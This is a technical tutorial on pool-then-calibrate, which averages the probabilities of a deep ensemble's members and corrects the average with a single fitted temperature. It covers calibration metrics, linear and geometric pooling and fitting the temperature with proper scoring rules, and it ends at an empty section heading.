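# Pool-then-calibrate: correcting an ensemble's averaged probabilities with one temperature

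## Ensembles, predicted probabilities and calibration

Pool-then-calibrate is a method for correcting the probabilities that an ensemble of machine-learning classifiers produces. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed set. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called members, that are trained for the same task and whose outputs are combined. The method averages the members' probabilities, then sharpens or softens the average with a single number, the temperature, chosen using labelled examples not used in training. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) named the method in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, while studying image classifiers trained on very little data.

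The correction matters when people act on the probabilities. A radiologist will handle a scan marked "tumour, 95%" differently from one marked "tumour, 60%". If only 80% of the scans marked 95% show tumours, she will be overconfident about them, even if the classifier makes fewer mistakes than any alternative.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifying neural network produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. With K classes and logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

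p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network has to tell cats, dogs and toads apart, and it produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for toad. The predicted class is cat because it has the largest probability, and that probability, 0.665, is the confidence of the prediction.

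Only the differences between logits affect the result. Adding 5 to all three would multiply every exponential by about 148, and this factor would cancel in the division. Anyone who has a vector of probabilities but not the logits behind it can therefore use the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The logarithms of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, which are the original logits, each lowered by 2.408, so the softmax returns the same three probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the substitution stays exact when one first multiplies the scores by any positive constant, which is what a temperature does. Ensembles need this substitution because an average of several probability vectors did not come out of any softmax and has no logits of its own, but one can always take its logarithm.

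### Deep ensembles

Two training runs of the same network on the same data rarely end with the same weights, because each run starts from different random weights and improves them in small steps. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the resulting networks as different but equivalent, since their loss and accuracy are usually very close. Their predictions on a particular input can still differ.

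A deep ensemble exploits this. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training M copies of one network independently, each from its own random start and with the training examples in its own random order, and averaging the probabilities. They recommended M = 5 as a default. If p_m stands for the probabilities from member m, the ensemble's prediction is

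p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_M) / M.

With two members that give a photograph (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) for cat, dog and toad, p̄ is (0.70, 0.24, 0.06).

Researchers had long combined networks to raise accuracy, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues studied such ensembles as a source of better probabilities. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, five networks gave most of the improvement that ten did. The error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average over examples of minus the log of the probability given to the true class, fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then 0.789.

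They also tried bagging, an older way of making members differ in which each member trains on a random resample of the data, and found that it made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks perform worse with fewer of them. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, likewise name the random starting weights as the main source of difference between members, with the order of the examples contributing less. An ensemble of M networks takes roughly M times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

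Ensemble members differ more on some inputs than on others. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters, which were not in the training data. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that resemble no digit. An ensemble's disagreement is the spread of its members' predictions on a single input, and the later argument over pool-then-calibrate depends on it.

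### Calibration

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) introduces calibration with the example of a weather forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. One day's weather can't show whether she was right to say 70%, because both rain and sun are compatible with that forecast. She is calibrated if, over a long record, it rained on about 70% of the days when she said 70%, and her 10% and 90% forecasts pass the same check.

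The usual definition of calibration for classifiers concerns only the predicted class. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, its predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p. For example, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence is lower. A classifier can be very accurate and still badly calibrated, for example if it is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 0.80.

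This definition is fairly weak, since it ignores every probability except the largest. Pavlovic gives the example of two classifiers that label the same road scene as "person", "animal" or "no creature". Both may assign the same probability to "no creature" but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal", a difference that should matter for a self-driving car. A stricter definition uses the whole vector of probabilities. Among all inputs that receive the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), one tenth should belong to the first class, two tenths to the second and seven tenths to the third. Checking this takes far more data, because few inputs share the same vector, so most experiments use the weaker definition.

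### Reliability curves and the expected calibration error

Even the weaker version must be approximated, because a classifier seldom gives exactly the same confidence twice. The standard method is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. A reliability curve plots this comparison. Guo and colleagues plot accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal, so a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. Rahaman and Thiery instead plot accuracy minus confidence, so the curve is flat at zero for a calibrated classifier, above zero for an underconfident one and below zero for an overconfident one.

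The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number: the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. If bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, with average confidence conf_b and accuracy acc_b, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

Take twenty predictions and two bins, one for confidences up to 0.5 and one for those above.

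| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.44 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.040 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 15 | 0.90 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.040 + 0.075 = 0.115. This classifier is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. The ECE formula takes absolute values, so one needs the reliability curve to see the direction of each error.

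ECE also depends on the bins. Pavlovic calculates an ECE of about 0.104 for nine predictions sorted into five bins. The same predictions in ten bins, each including its upper edge, give about 0.18. Wide bins can hide errors completely because opposite errors within a bin cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also points out. Suppose ten predictions have confidence 0.60 and eight are right, while ten more have confidence 0.90 and seven are right. In a single bin, the average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.75 raises the ECE to 0.20. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore warrant some caution, particularly on small test sets.

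A deeper problem is that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains as often as she says. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful. Both have an ECE of zero, but the NLL is about 0.61 for the first and 0.33 for the second, where lower is better. The same can happen with classifiers. Pavlovic notes that answering "cat, 0.7" every time for a set of seven cats, two dogs and one toad yields an ECE of zero. Careful studies therefore report the NLL or another proper scoring rule (a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities) beside the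 ECE.

### Temperature scaling for a single network

In 2017 Guo and colleagues proposed correcting a miscalibrated network by dividing all its logits by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. They choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out examples. A T above 1 softens the prediction, so at T = 2 the cat, dog and toad probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. A T below 1 sharpens it, and at T = 0.5 the same probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the statistician David Cox used the same one-number rescaling in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

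Despite its simplicity, the correction reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. More flexible corrections with many fitted numbers often did worse because they overfitted the held-out examples.

Nearly all the networks in that study were overconfident, and Guo and colleagues offered a partial explanation without claiming to have found the cause. Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, further training can still lower the training loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a part of training when the test NLL got worse.

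Later work found that models are not always overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image networks were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Two brain-scan classifiers in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) were mildly underconfident too, with a fitted temperature of about 0.62. Language models, however, can be heavily overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested them as content moderators and found that every general-purpose model was overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. A user therefore has to fit the temperature rather than guess it from the type of model.

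These corrections all dealt with one network at a time. In an ensemble, averaging changes the confidence before anyone applies a temperature. If one member gives cat 0.9 and another gives dog 0.9, their average gives each class at most 0.5. Whether that is an improvement depends on how confident the members should have been. Applying the 2017 correction to the ensemble's average raises three questions: how to fit the temperature, whether to average before or after scaling, and whether a single temperature can be enough when the averaged probabilities mix label noise with model uncertainty.

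## Averaging the members and scaling the result

Pool-then-calibrate takes the M probability vectors that an ensemble's members give for one input and returns a single vector, q. It has four steps:

1. Average the members' probabilities class by class to get p̄.
2. Take the logarithm of each entry of p̄.
3. Divide every logarithm by the temperature T.
4. Apply the softmax.

In one line,

q = softmax(log p̄ / T).

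The logarithms in step 2 stand in for the logits that an average lacks. Since exp(log p̄_k / T) equals p̄_k^(1/T), the last three steps amount to raising each averaged probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total. With β = 1/T,

q_k = p̄_k^β / (p̄_1^β + … + p̄_K^β).

At T = 1 the power is 1 and q is simply p̄.

Rahaman and Thiery first posted the method in July 2020 and published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. They knew of no earlier study of it, although ensemble averaging and temperature scaling were both already familiar. They fit the temperature T to held-out labelled examples using a proper scoring rule.

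### A worked example

Suppose three members classify a photograph that may show a cat, a dog or a toad, and that T is 0.8, so β is 1.25.

| | Cat | Dog | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Member 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average, p̄ | 0.600 | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| Logarithm of p̄ | −0.511 | −1.322 | −2.015 |
| Divided by 0.8 | −0.639 | −1.652 | −2.519 |
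| Exponential | 0.528 | 0.192 | 0.081 |
| Divided by their sum, q | 0.660 | 0.239 | 0.101 |

The temperature changes the ratios between class probabilities. In p̄ a cat is 2.25 times as likely as a dog, and in q it is about 2.76 times as likely (2.25^1.25).

Replacing p̄ with q lowers the NLL from 0.511 to 0.416 if the photograph shows a cat, but raises it from 2.015 to 2.296 if it shows a toad. We can't tell from one photograph whether q is better than p̄, so T has to be fitted to many labelled examples.

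Step 1 can use other pools besides the plain average. Rahaman and Thiery also tried a median pool, which takes the median of the members' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, the medians are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as member 2's prediction. They also tried a trimmed pool, which discards a set percentage of outlying predictions before averaging. Both should resist a single bad member better than the average does, but neither gave a consistent gain across the five image datasets they used to compare the pools. The plain average, which statisticians call the linear pool, is therefore the usual first step.

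### The log of the average and the average of the logs

The phrase "aggregated log-probabilities" can describe two different calculations. Pool-then-calibrate averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. The alternative is to take each member's logarithms first and average those. Exponentiating and renormalising that second average gives the geometric pool:

g_k = (p_1,k × … × p_M,k)^(1/M) / Z,

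where p_m,k is member m's probability for class k and Z is the sum of the numerators over all classes. Other names for it are the logarithmic pool and, less precisely, the product of experts.

Averaging the members' raw logits also produces the geometric pool, because each member's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant, which cancels in the softmax. Averaging M logit vectors, dividing by T and applying the softmax is therefore a different method from pool-then-calibrate, though the code looks almost the same.

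In the example, the geometric means are 0.577 for cat, 0.229 for dog and 0.126 for toad. Dividing by their sum, 0.932, gives (0.619, 0.246, 0.135), compared with (0.600, 0.267, 0.133) for the linear pool. No temperature turns one into the other, because a temperature would move the cat-to-dog and dog-to-toad ratios in the same direction. The geometric pool has a larger cat-to-dog ratio than the linear pool (2.52 against 2.25) but a smaller dog-to-toad ratio (1.82 against 2.00).

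The two pools coincide when all members give the same probabilities. They can also coincide by symmetry. For example, members that give (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) yield (0.5, 0.5) under either pool. With two members and two classes, the pools coincide only when the members' probabilities are identical or mirror images.

The linear and geometric pools often differ only slightly. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, combine reports of 0.3 and 0.8 and get 0.55 from the linear pool and 0.57 from the geometric pool. The difference becomes large when one member assigns an outcome a probability close to zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5), whose geometric pool is about (0.03, 0.97). Their linear pool is about (0.25, 0.75). In the geometric pool, a near-zero probability from one member pulls the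 result down however many others disagree, and an exact zero makes the result zero.

As an extreme case, suppose one member gives (0.55, 0.45, 0) for cat, dog and toad, and another gives (0, 0.45, 0.55). The linear pool is (0.275, 0.45, 0.275), which makes dog the top class although it is neither member's top class. The geometric pool is (0, 1, 0). Dog gets a probability of 1, although both members gave it only 0.45, because each of the other classes has a zero from one member. In theory a softmax doesn't output exact zeros, but a probability of one in a million has much the same effect.

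#### Which pool suits an ensemble

Tammet and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on how the reports came about. Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. If Z denotes the alternative that holds, then

P(Y = k) = Σ_m P(Z = m) · P(Y = k | Z = m),

and with equal weights on M alternatives this is the linear pool. One can view a deep ensemble this way, with each member as a candidate account of the data. Multiplying the members' odds would be correct if each had seen independent evidence and started from the same prior, and for 0.3 and 0.8 it gives 0.63. Members trained on the same examples don't meet that condition. The geometric pool is exact in some other cases, such as when two reports repeat the same evidence.

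The candidate-model reading is an interpretation, however, and one can also ask which pool scores better. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, treat both pools as members of one family, the power means. For each class they compute

((p_1,k^r + … + p_M,k^r) / M)^(1/r)

and then renormalise. Setting r = 1 gives the linear pool, and letting r shrink to 0 gives the geometric pool. They prove that for any r from 0 to 1 the pool's loss on every single example is no higher than the average of the members' losses. Outside that range they construct cases where the guarantee fails.

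The three-member example illustrates the theorem. The table gives the NLL for each possible true class.

| | If cat | If dog | If toad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the members' losses | 0.550 | 1.474 | 2.072 |
| Linear pool | 0.511 | 1.322 | 2.015 |
| Geometric pool | 0.479 | 1.404 | 2.001 |
| Pool-then-calibrate, T = 0.8 | 0.416 | 1.429 | 2.296 |

Both pools beat the members' average whatever the photograph shows. The geometric pool does so by −log Z, which is 0.071, in every column. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that the geometric pool's gain depends only on the predictions, while the linear pool's gain depends on which class is true. Here the linear pool gains most, 0.152, if the animal is a dog, the class on which the members differ by the largest factor.

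The last row shows that the guarantee doesn't hold after temperature scaling. If the animal is a toad, the sharpened prediction has a loss of 2.296, above the members' average of 2.072. A fitted temperature lowers the average loss over many examples but can raise the loss on some of them.

In tests with ensembles of ten networks, Razafindralambo and colleagues found that no pool was best on every dataset. The best r was between 1.2 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100, between 0.3 and 0.5 on images of skin lesions, and between 0.6 and 1 on film reviews. The linear pool did relatively poorly on the skin lesions, where about two thirds of the images belong to one class. They compared the pools without fitting a temperature, so part of the difference may come from one pool being too sharp or too soft overall, which a temperature could correct.

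Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the linear pool is still the more common choice. They also measured how the gain from pooling changes as language models grow, and found similar trends for both pools.

The geometric pool is convenient because dividing the members' log-probabilities by a shared T and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then dividing. The order does matter for the linear pool. Forecasters have also long used the geometric pool with a correction called extremizing, in which they average the log-odds and then multiply by a number above 1. This amounts to using a temperature below 1. Two studies that Tammet and colleagues cite found that extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

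### What the temperature changes in a prediction

As with a single network, the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes or the accuracy, because raising numbers to a positive power preserves their order. With the full CIFAR-100 training set, Rahaman and Thiery report an average accuracy of 70.8% for the individual members and 78.4% for the ensemble's averaged prediction, both before and after scaling, so all of the gain came from averaging.

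Temperature scaling also preserves exact ties, since equal numbers raised to the same power remain equal. If p̄ is 0.4 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.2 for toad, cat and dog will have equal probabilities at any temperature.

What T does change is how concentrated the prediction is. The usual measure is the entropy,

H(q) = −Σ_k q_k log q_k,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when every class has an equal share. For three classes the maximum is 1.099. Applied to the average from the worked example, different temperatures give the following.

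| T | Cat | Dog | Toad | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.158 | 0.040 | 0.597 |
| 0.8 | 0.660 | 0.239 | 0.101 | 0.848 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 0.468 | 0.312 | 0.220 | 1.052 |
| 10 | 0.359 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 1.097 |

The entropy rises with T for every starting vector except a uniform one, which no temperature can alter. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof. The derivative of the entropy with respect to β is

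dH/dβ = −β · Var(log p̄_k),

where the variance is over classes drawn with probabilities q. A variance is never negative, so raising β, which means lowering T, can only reduce the entropy. In the example the variance at T = 1 is 0.303. Moving β from 1 to 1.25 should thus lower the entropy by about 0.25 × 0.303 = 0.076, and the table shows a fall of 0.080. The formula also explains why temperature has little effect on a nearly uniform prediction, whose log-probabilities hardly vary.

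The limits follow from the same power form. As T approaches 0, q approaches a one-hot vector on the top class. If several classes tie for the top, they share the probability equally. As T grows without bound, q approaches the uniform vector, except that a class every member gave exactly zero stays at zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

Between these limits, the temperature-scaled vector is closer to p̄ than any other probability vector with the same entropy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Mattei and Loureiro trace versions of this result back to at least 1978. The result requires p̄ to have a unique top class and no zero probabilities.

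They also prove a new result about more flexible corrections that multiply the whole vector of log-probabilities by a K-by-K matrix and add a separate constant for each class. If such a correction never changes the top class, whatever the input, it must be equivalent to a single temperature. A more flexible correction that always preserves the top class must therefore be nonlinear.

These results hold for each prediction separately but may not hold for totals over many predictions. Suppose half of the photographs get (0.99, 0.01) for cat and dog and the other half get (0.30, 0.70). The average probability of a cat is 0.645. At T = 2 the two vectors soften to (0.909, 0.091) and (0.396, 0.604). Both are closer to even, but the average probability of a cat rises to 0.652. A user who adds up predicted probabilities to estimate how many cats a collection contains will therefore get a different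 estimate after scaling, and it may be further from an even split although each prediction is softer.

### The ranking of inputs by confidence

Many systems use confidence to decide which predictions to accept. A hospital might accept a classifier's most confident readings and send the rest to a radiologist. These decisions depend on how the inputs rank by confidence, and a correction that preserves the order of the classes within each prediction can still change that ranking.

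With two classes, the more confident of two predictions remains more confident after scaling. If the top class has probability c, its scaled probability at inverse temperature β is c^β / (c^β + (1 − c)^β), which increases with c at any temperature.

With three or more classes the order can change. Compare these two averages:

| | p̄ | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 0.8 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
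| Photograph A | (0.52, 0.47, 0.01) | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.550 |
| Photograph B | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.500 | 0.543 | 0.667 |

A starts out ahead, but B overtakes it at a temperature of about 0.87. The reason lies in the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the scaled confidence as

1 / (1 + Σ_j r_j^(1/T)),

where r_j is the probability of class j divided by that of the top class, and the sum leaves out the top class itself. Photograph A has one close rival with a ratio of 0.904, and squaring that at T = 0.5 only brings it down to 0.817. Both rivals of photograph B have a ratio of 0.5, which squaring cuts to 0.25. Sharpening removes distant rivals much faster than close ones.

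Softening can also change how inputs rank by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of three images with four classes, whose confidences at T = 1 are 0.450, 0.400 and 0.380. The second image ranks first at T = 0.3, with 0.771, and last at T = 3, with 0.296. Its probabilities at T = 1 are 0.4 for one class and 0.2 for each of the other three, so no other class is close to the top one, but all three have some probability. The ranking matters for the networks in that paper because they stop computing early once an intermediate prediction is confident enough.

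It is less clear how much this reordering helps in practice. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Temperature scaling improved this measure for most of the classifiers, a benefit they describe as large. Rabanser and Papernot are more sceptical. They measured how far three network designs on CIFAR-100 fell short of an ideal ranking, in which every correct prediction comes before every wrong one. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left this shortfall largely unchanged, while averaging five networks reduced it the most of the methods they tried.

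Both studies scaled single networks, so neither measures the effect of scaling after averaging. However, the CIFAR-100 comparison suggests that most of the improvement in ranking will come from step 1. A confidence threshold set on p̄ needs to be reset for q, because the old threshold will accept a different share of the inputs and, with more than two classes, possibly different inputs.

### Cost

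For each new input, pool-then-calibrate needs one forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output) through each of the M members, the same as plain averaging. The correction adds K logarithms, K divisions and one softmax, which take negligible computation compared with running even one network. Besides the members, the user has to store only one number, the temperature T. Rahaman and Thiery used 30 members in their main experiments, so each prediction took 30 forward passes.

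The method needs only the members' probabilities, not their weights or logits, so the members can have different designs or run on a remote service that returns only probabilities. The averaging doesn't depend on T, so a user can run the members once on the calibration set, save p̄ for each example, and try any number of temperatures without running them again.

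## Fitting the temperature with a proper scoring rule

The temperature of 0.8 in the worked example was arbitrary. In practice, a user fits T to a calibration set of labelled examples that no member saw in training. She scores the scaled predictions at different temperatures and keeps the T with the best average score. The chosen T depends on the scoring rule, and some rules that look sensible lead to useless temperatures.

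### Scores that favour the true probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7, and her reward is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she says 0.7, her expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she says 1, it is 0.7, so she does better by exaggerating. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls this reward the linear score and warns against it despite its intuitive appeal.

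A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate. Let π = (π_1, …, π_K) be the true class probabilities for an input, and let S(q, k) be the loss for predicting q when the true class is k. The expected loss of q is Σ_k π_k S(q, k). The rule is proper if no q has a lower expected loss than π, and strictly proper if every other q has a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery define S as a reward, so their inequality is reversed. Researchers developed these rules in the 1970s to judge forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts.

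The NLL is strictly proper. Its loss on one example is −log q_k, so predicting q instead of π raises the expected loss by

Σ_k π_k log(π_k / q_k) = −Σ_k π_k log(q_k / π_k).

For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. So if every π_k is positive, the excess loss −Σ_k π_k log(q_k/π_k) is at least −Σ_k π_k (q_k/π_k − 1) = −Σ_k q_k + Σ_k π_k = −1 + 1 = 0, and it equals 0 only when q = π. This excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and q.

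The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared error on the probabilities, Σ_k (q_k − y_k)², where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Since y_k has mean π_k and variance π_k(1 − π_k), the expected score is

Σ_k (q_k − π_k)² + Σ_k π_k(1 − π_k).

The second sum doesn't depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when q = π. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper too, and its excess loss is the squared distance between q and π.

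Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because any prediction with the right top class scores equally well. We can't use it to choose the temperature T, since changing T never changes the top class.

Gneiting and Raftery also explain that if some value of a model's parameter yields the true probabilities, fitting the parameter by optimising the average of a strictly proper score converges to that value as the data grow. Maximum likelihood is the special case that uses the NLL. However, a temperature can only sharpen or soften p̄, so usually no T yields the true probabilities. The fit then finds the T that comes closest on average, which can differ between the NLL and the Brier score. Rahaman and Thiery minimised the NLL in all their experiments.

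### A single minimum

Write p̄_ik for the average probability of class k on calibration example i, and y_i for that example's true class. With β = 1/T, the NLL of the scaled predictions over n examples is

L(β) = (1/n) Σ_i [ log Σ_k p̄_ik^β − β log p̄_i,y_i ].

Its slope is

L′(β) = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_k q_ik log p̄_ik − log p̄_i,y_i ],

where q_ik is the scaled probability at β. The inner sum is the mean of log p̄ over the classes, weighted by the scaled prediction. Call it m_i. As β rises, each q_ik changes at the rate q_ik (log p̄_ik − m_i), so differentiating once more gives

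L″(β) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k q_ik (log p̄_ik − m_i)².

Each inner sum is the variance of log p̄ over classes drawn with probabilities q_ik, the same variance that controls how fast the entropy changes with β. Variances are never negative, so L is convex in β and, unless every prediction is uniform, has at most one minimum. L is not convex in T, because it levels off at log K as T grows, but it still has at most one minimum in T, since each T corresponds to exactly one β.

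At the minimum the slope is zero, which means that

Σ_i log p̄_i,y_i = Σ_i Σ_k q_ik log p̄_ik.

The left side is the sum of the log-probabilities that the ensemble gave to the true classes. The right side is what that sum would be on average if the labels were drawn from the scaled predictions. If the left side is larger, the ensemble gave the true classes higher log-probabilities overall than the scaled predictions imply, so the fit lowers T. If it is smaller, the fit raises T.

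Guo and colleagues derive the same condition for a single network's logits. They also observe that, at the fitted temperature, the NLL on the calibration set equals the average entropy of the scaled predictions. Comparing the two is an easy way to check that a search has converged. They add that, among all the ways of assigning probabilities to the calibration examples that satisfy the condition, temperature scaling has the highest total entropy.

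No temperature satisfies the condition in two cases. If the ensemble's top class is correct on every calibration example, sharpening always lowers the NLL, and the best T shrinks towards zero. If the true classes have no higher log-probabilities on average than classes picked at random, the best T grows without bound, and every prediction approaches uniform.

The condition is one equation for the whole calibration set, so it can hold even if no single group of predictions is calibrated, as long as errors in opposite directions cancel.

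### Two fits by hand

Take a task with two classes and an ensemble that gives its top class a probability of 0.7 on every input, and suppose that 80% of its predictions are right. For a group of predictions like this one, the condition reduces to

(accuracy − scaled confidence) × log(p̄_top / p̄_other) = 0.

The logarithm, log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, isn't zero, so the scaled confidence has to be 0.8. That requires β × 0.847 = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, so β is 1.64 and T is about 0.61. This one temperature corrects the ensemble completely, lowering the NLL from 0.526 to 0.500, the lowest value possible when predictions are right 80% of the time and nothing indicates which ones are wrong.

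Now suppose the ensemble says 0.7 on half of the inputs and 0.9 on the other half, and is right 80% of the time in both groups. The first group is underconfident and the second overconfident. The condition adds the two groups together:

(0.8 − c_1) × 0.847 + (0.8 − c_2) × 2.197 = 0,

where c_1 and c_2 are the scaled confidences and 2.197 is log(0.9/0.1). The solution is T ≈ 1.25.

| | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 1.25 | NLL at T = 1 | At T = 1.25 |
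|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.526 | 0.546 |
| Second group | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.545 | 0.511 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.535 | 0.528 |

The overall NLL improves slightly, but the first group, which was already underconfident, moves further from 0.8. The remaining errors of the first and second groups contribute +0.116 and −0.116 to the sum, so they cancel. The temperature moves in the direction the second group needs because the condition weights each group's error by the log-odds, which are 2.6 times as large for predictions of 0.9 as for predictions of 0.7. Fitted separately, the groups would need temperatures of about 0.61 and 1.58. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues base their criticism of pool-then-calibrate in *JUCAL* (2026) on this kind of cancellation.

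### Why not minimise the ECE?

Even when calibration is the goal, choosing the T with the lowest ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins) can go wrong, as the two-group ensemble shows. According to Fredsgaard and Schmidt, Wu and Gales (2021) fit their temperatures this way in an earlier study of ensembles.

| Score to minimise | Best T | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
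| NLL | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Brier score | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| ECE, both groups in one bin | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| ECE, a bin for each group | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

With a single bin, the two groups' errors cancel and the ECE is already zero at T = 1, so a user would conclude that nothing needs fixing. With narrower bins that keep the groups apart, the ECE has two local minima. It is 0.085 at T = 1.58, where the second group is exactly calibrated, and 0.087 at T = 0.61, where the first group is. The higher temperature softens the probabilities and the lower one sharpens them, yet a slightly different sample could easily change which of the two gives the lower ECE.

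On real data, the ECE also jumps whenever a change in T moves a prediction across the edge of a bin. Small calibration sets make this worse. With the 15 bins that Guo and colleagues used, fifty examples would leave an average of about three per bin. Unlike the ECE, the NLL also depends on the true class's probability when that class isn't the top one.

The NLL and the Brier score give different temperatures here too, because no temperature brings both groups to 0.8. The NLL penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, so minimising it softens the predictions more. Gneiting and Raftery suggest choosing the scoring rule to fit the problem, which gives a user who worries most about confident mistakes a reason to prefer the NLL. The NLL is also convex in β, which the Brier score is not guaranteed to be.

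### Finding the minimum

Rahaman and Thiery used a grid search, computing the NLL at 100 temperatures evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10 and keeping the best. They found that this took less computation and was more robust than the alternatives. Neighbouring temperatures on the grid differ by about 7%, so the best one should be within about 3.5% of the optimal temperature. In the first hand-worked fit, an error of that size would raise the NLL by about 0.0002, so a finer grid would improve the fit very little.

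Fredsgaard and Schmidt ran L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its slopes, for at most 100 iterations. Guo and colleagues reported that a similar method needs about ten iterations and takes a fraction of a second. Because the NLL has only one local minimum, these searches should all find nearly the same temperature.

A fitted temperature at the edge of the grid is a warning sign. If the calibration set contains no mistakes, the grid search will return 0.01, which raises every probability to the power 100. A later mistake on an input with p̄ = (0.6, 0.4) would then have a loss of about 40, compared with 0.92 before scaling.

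### Which examples to use

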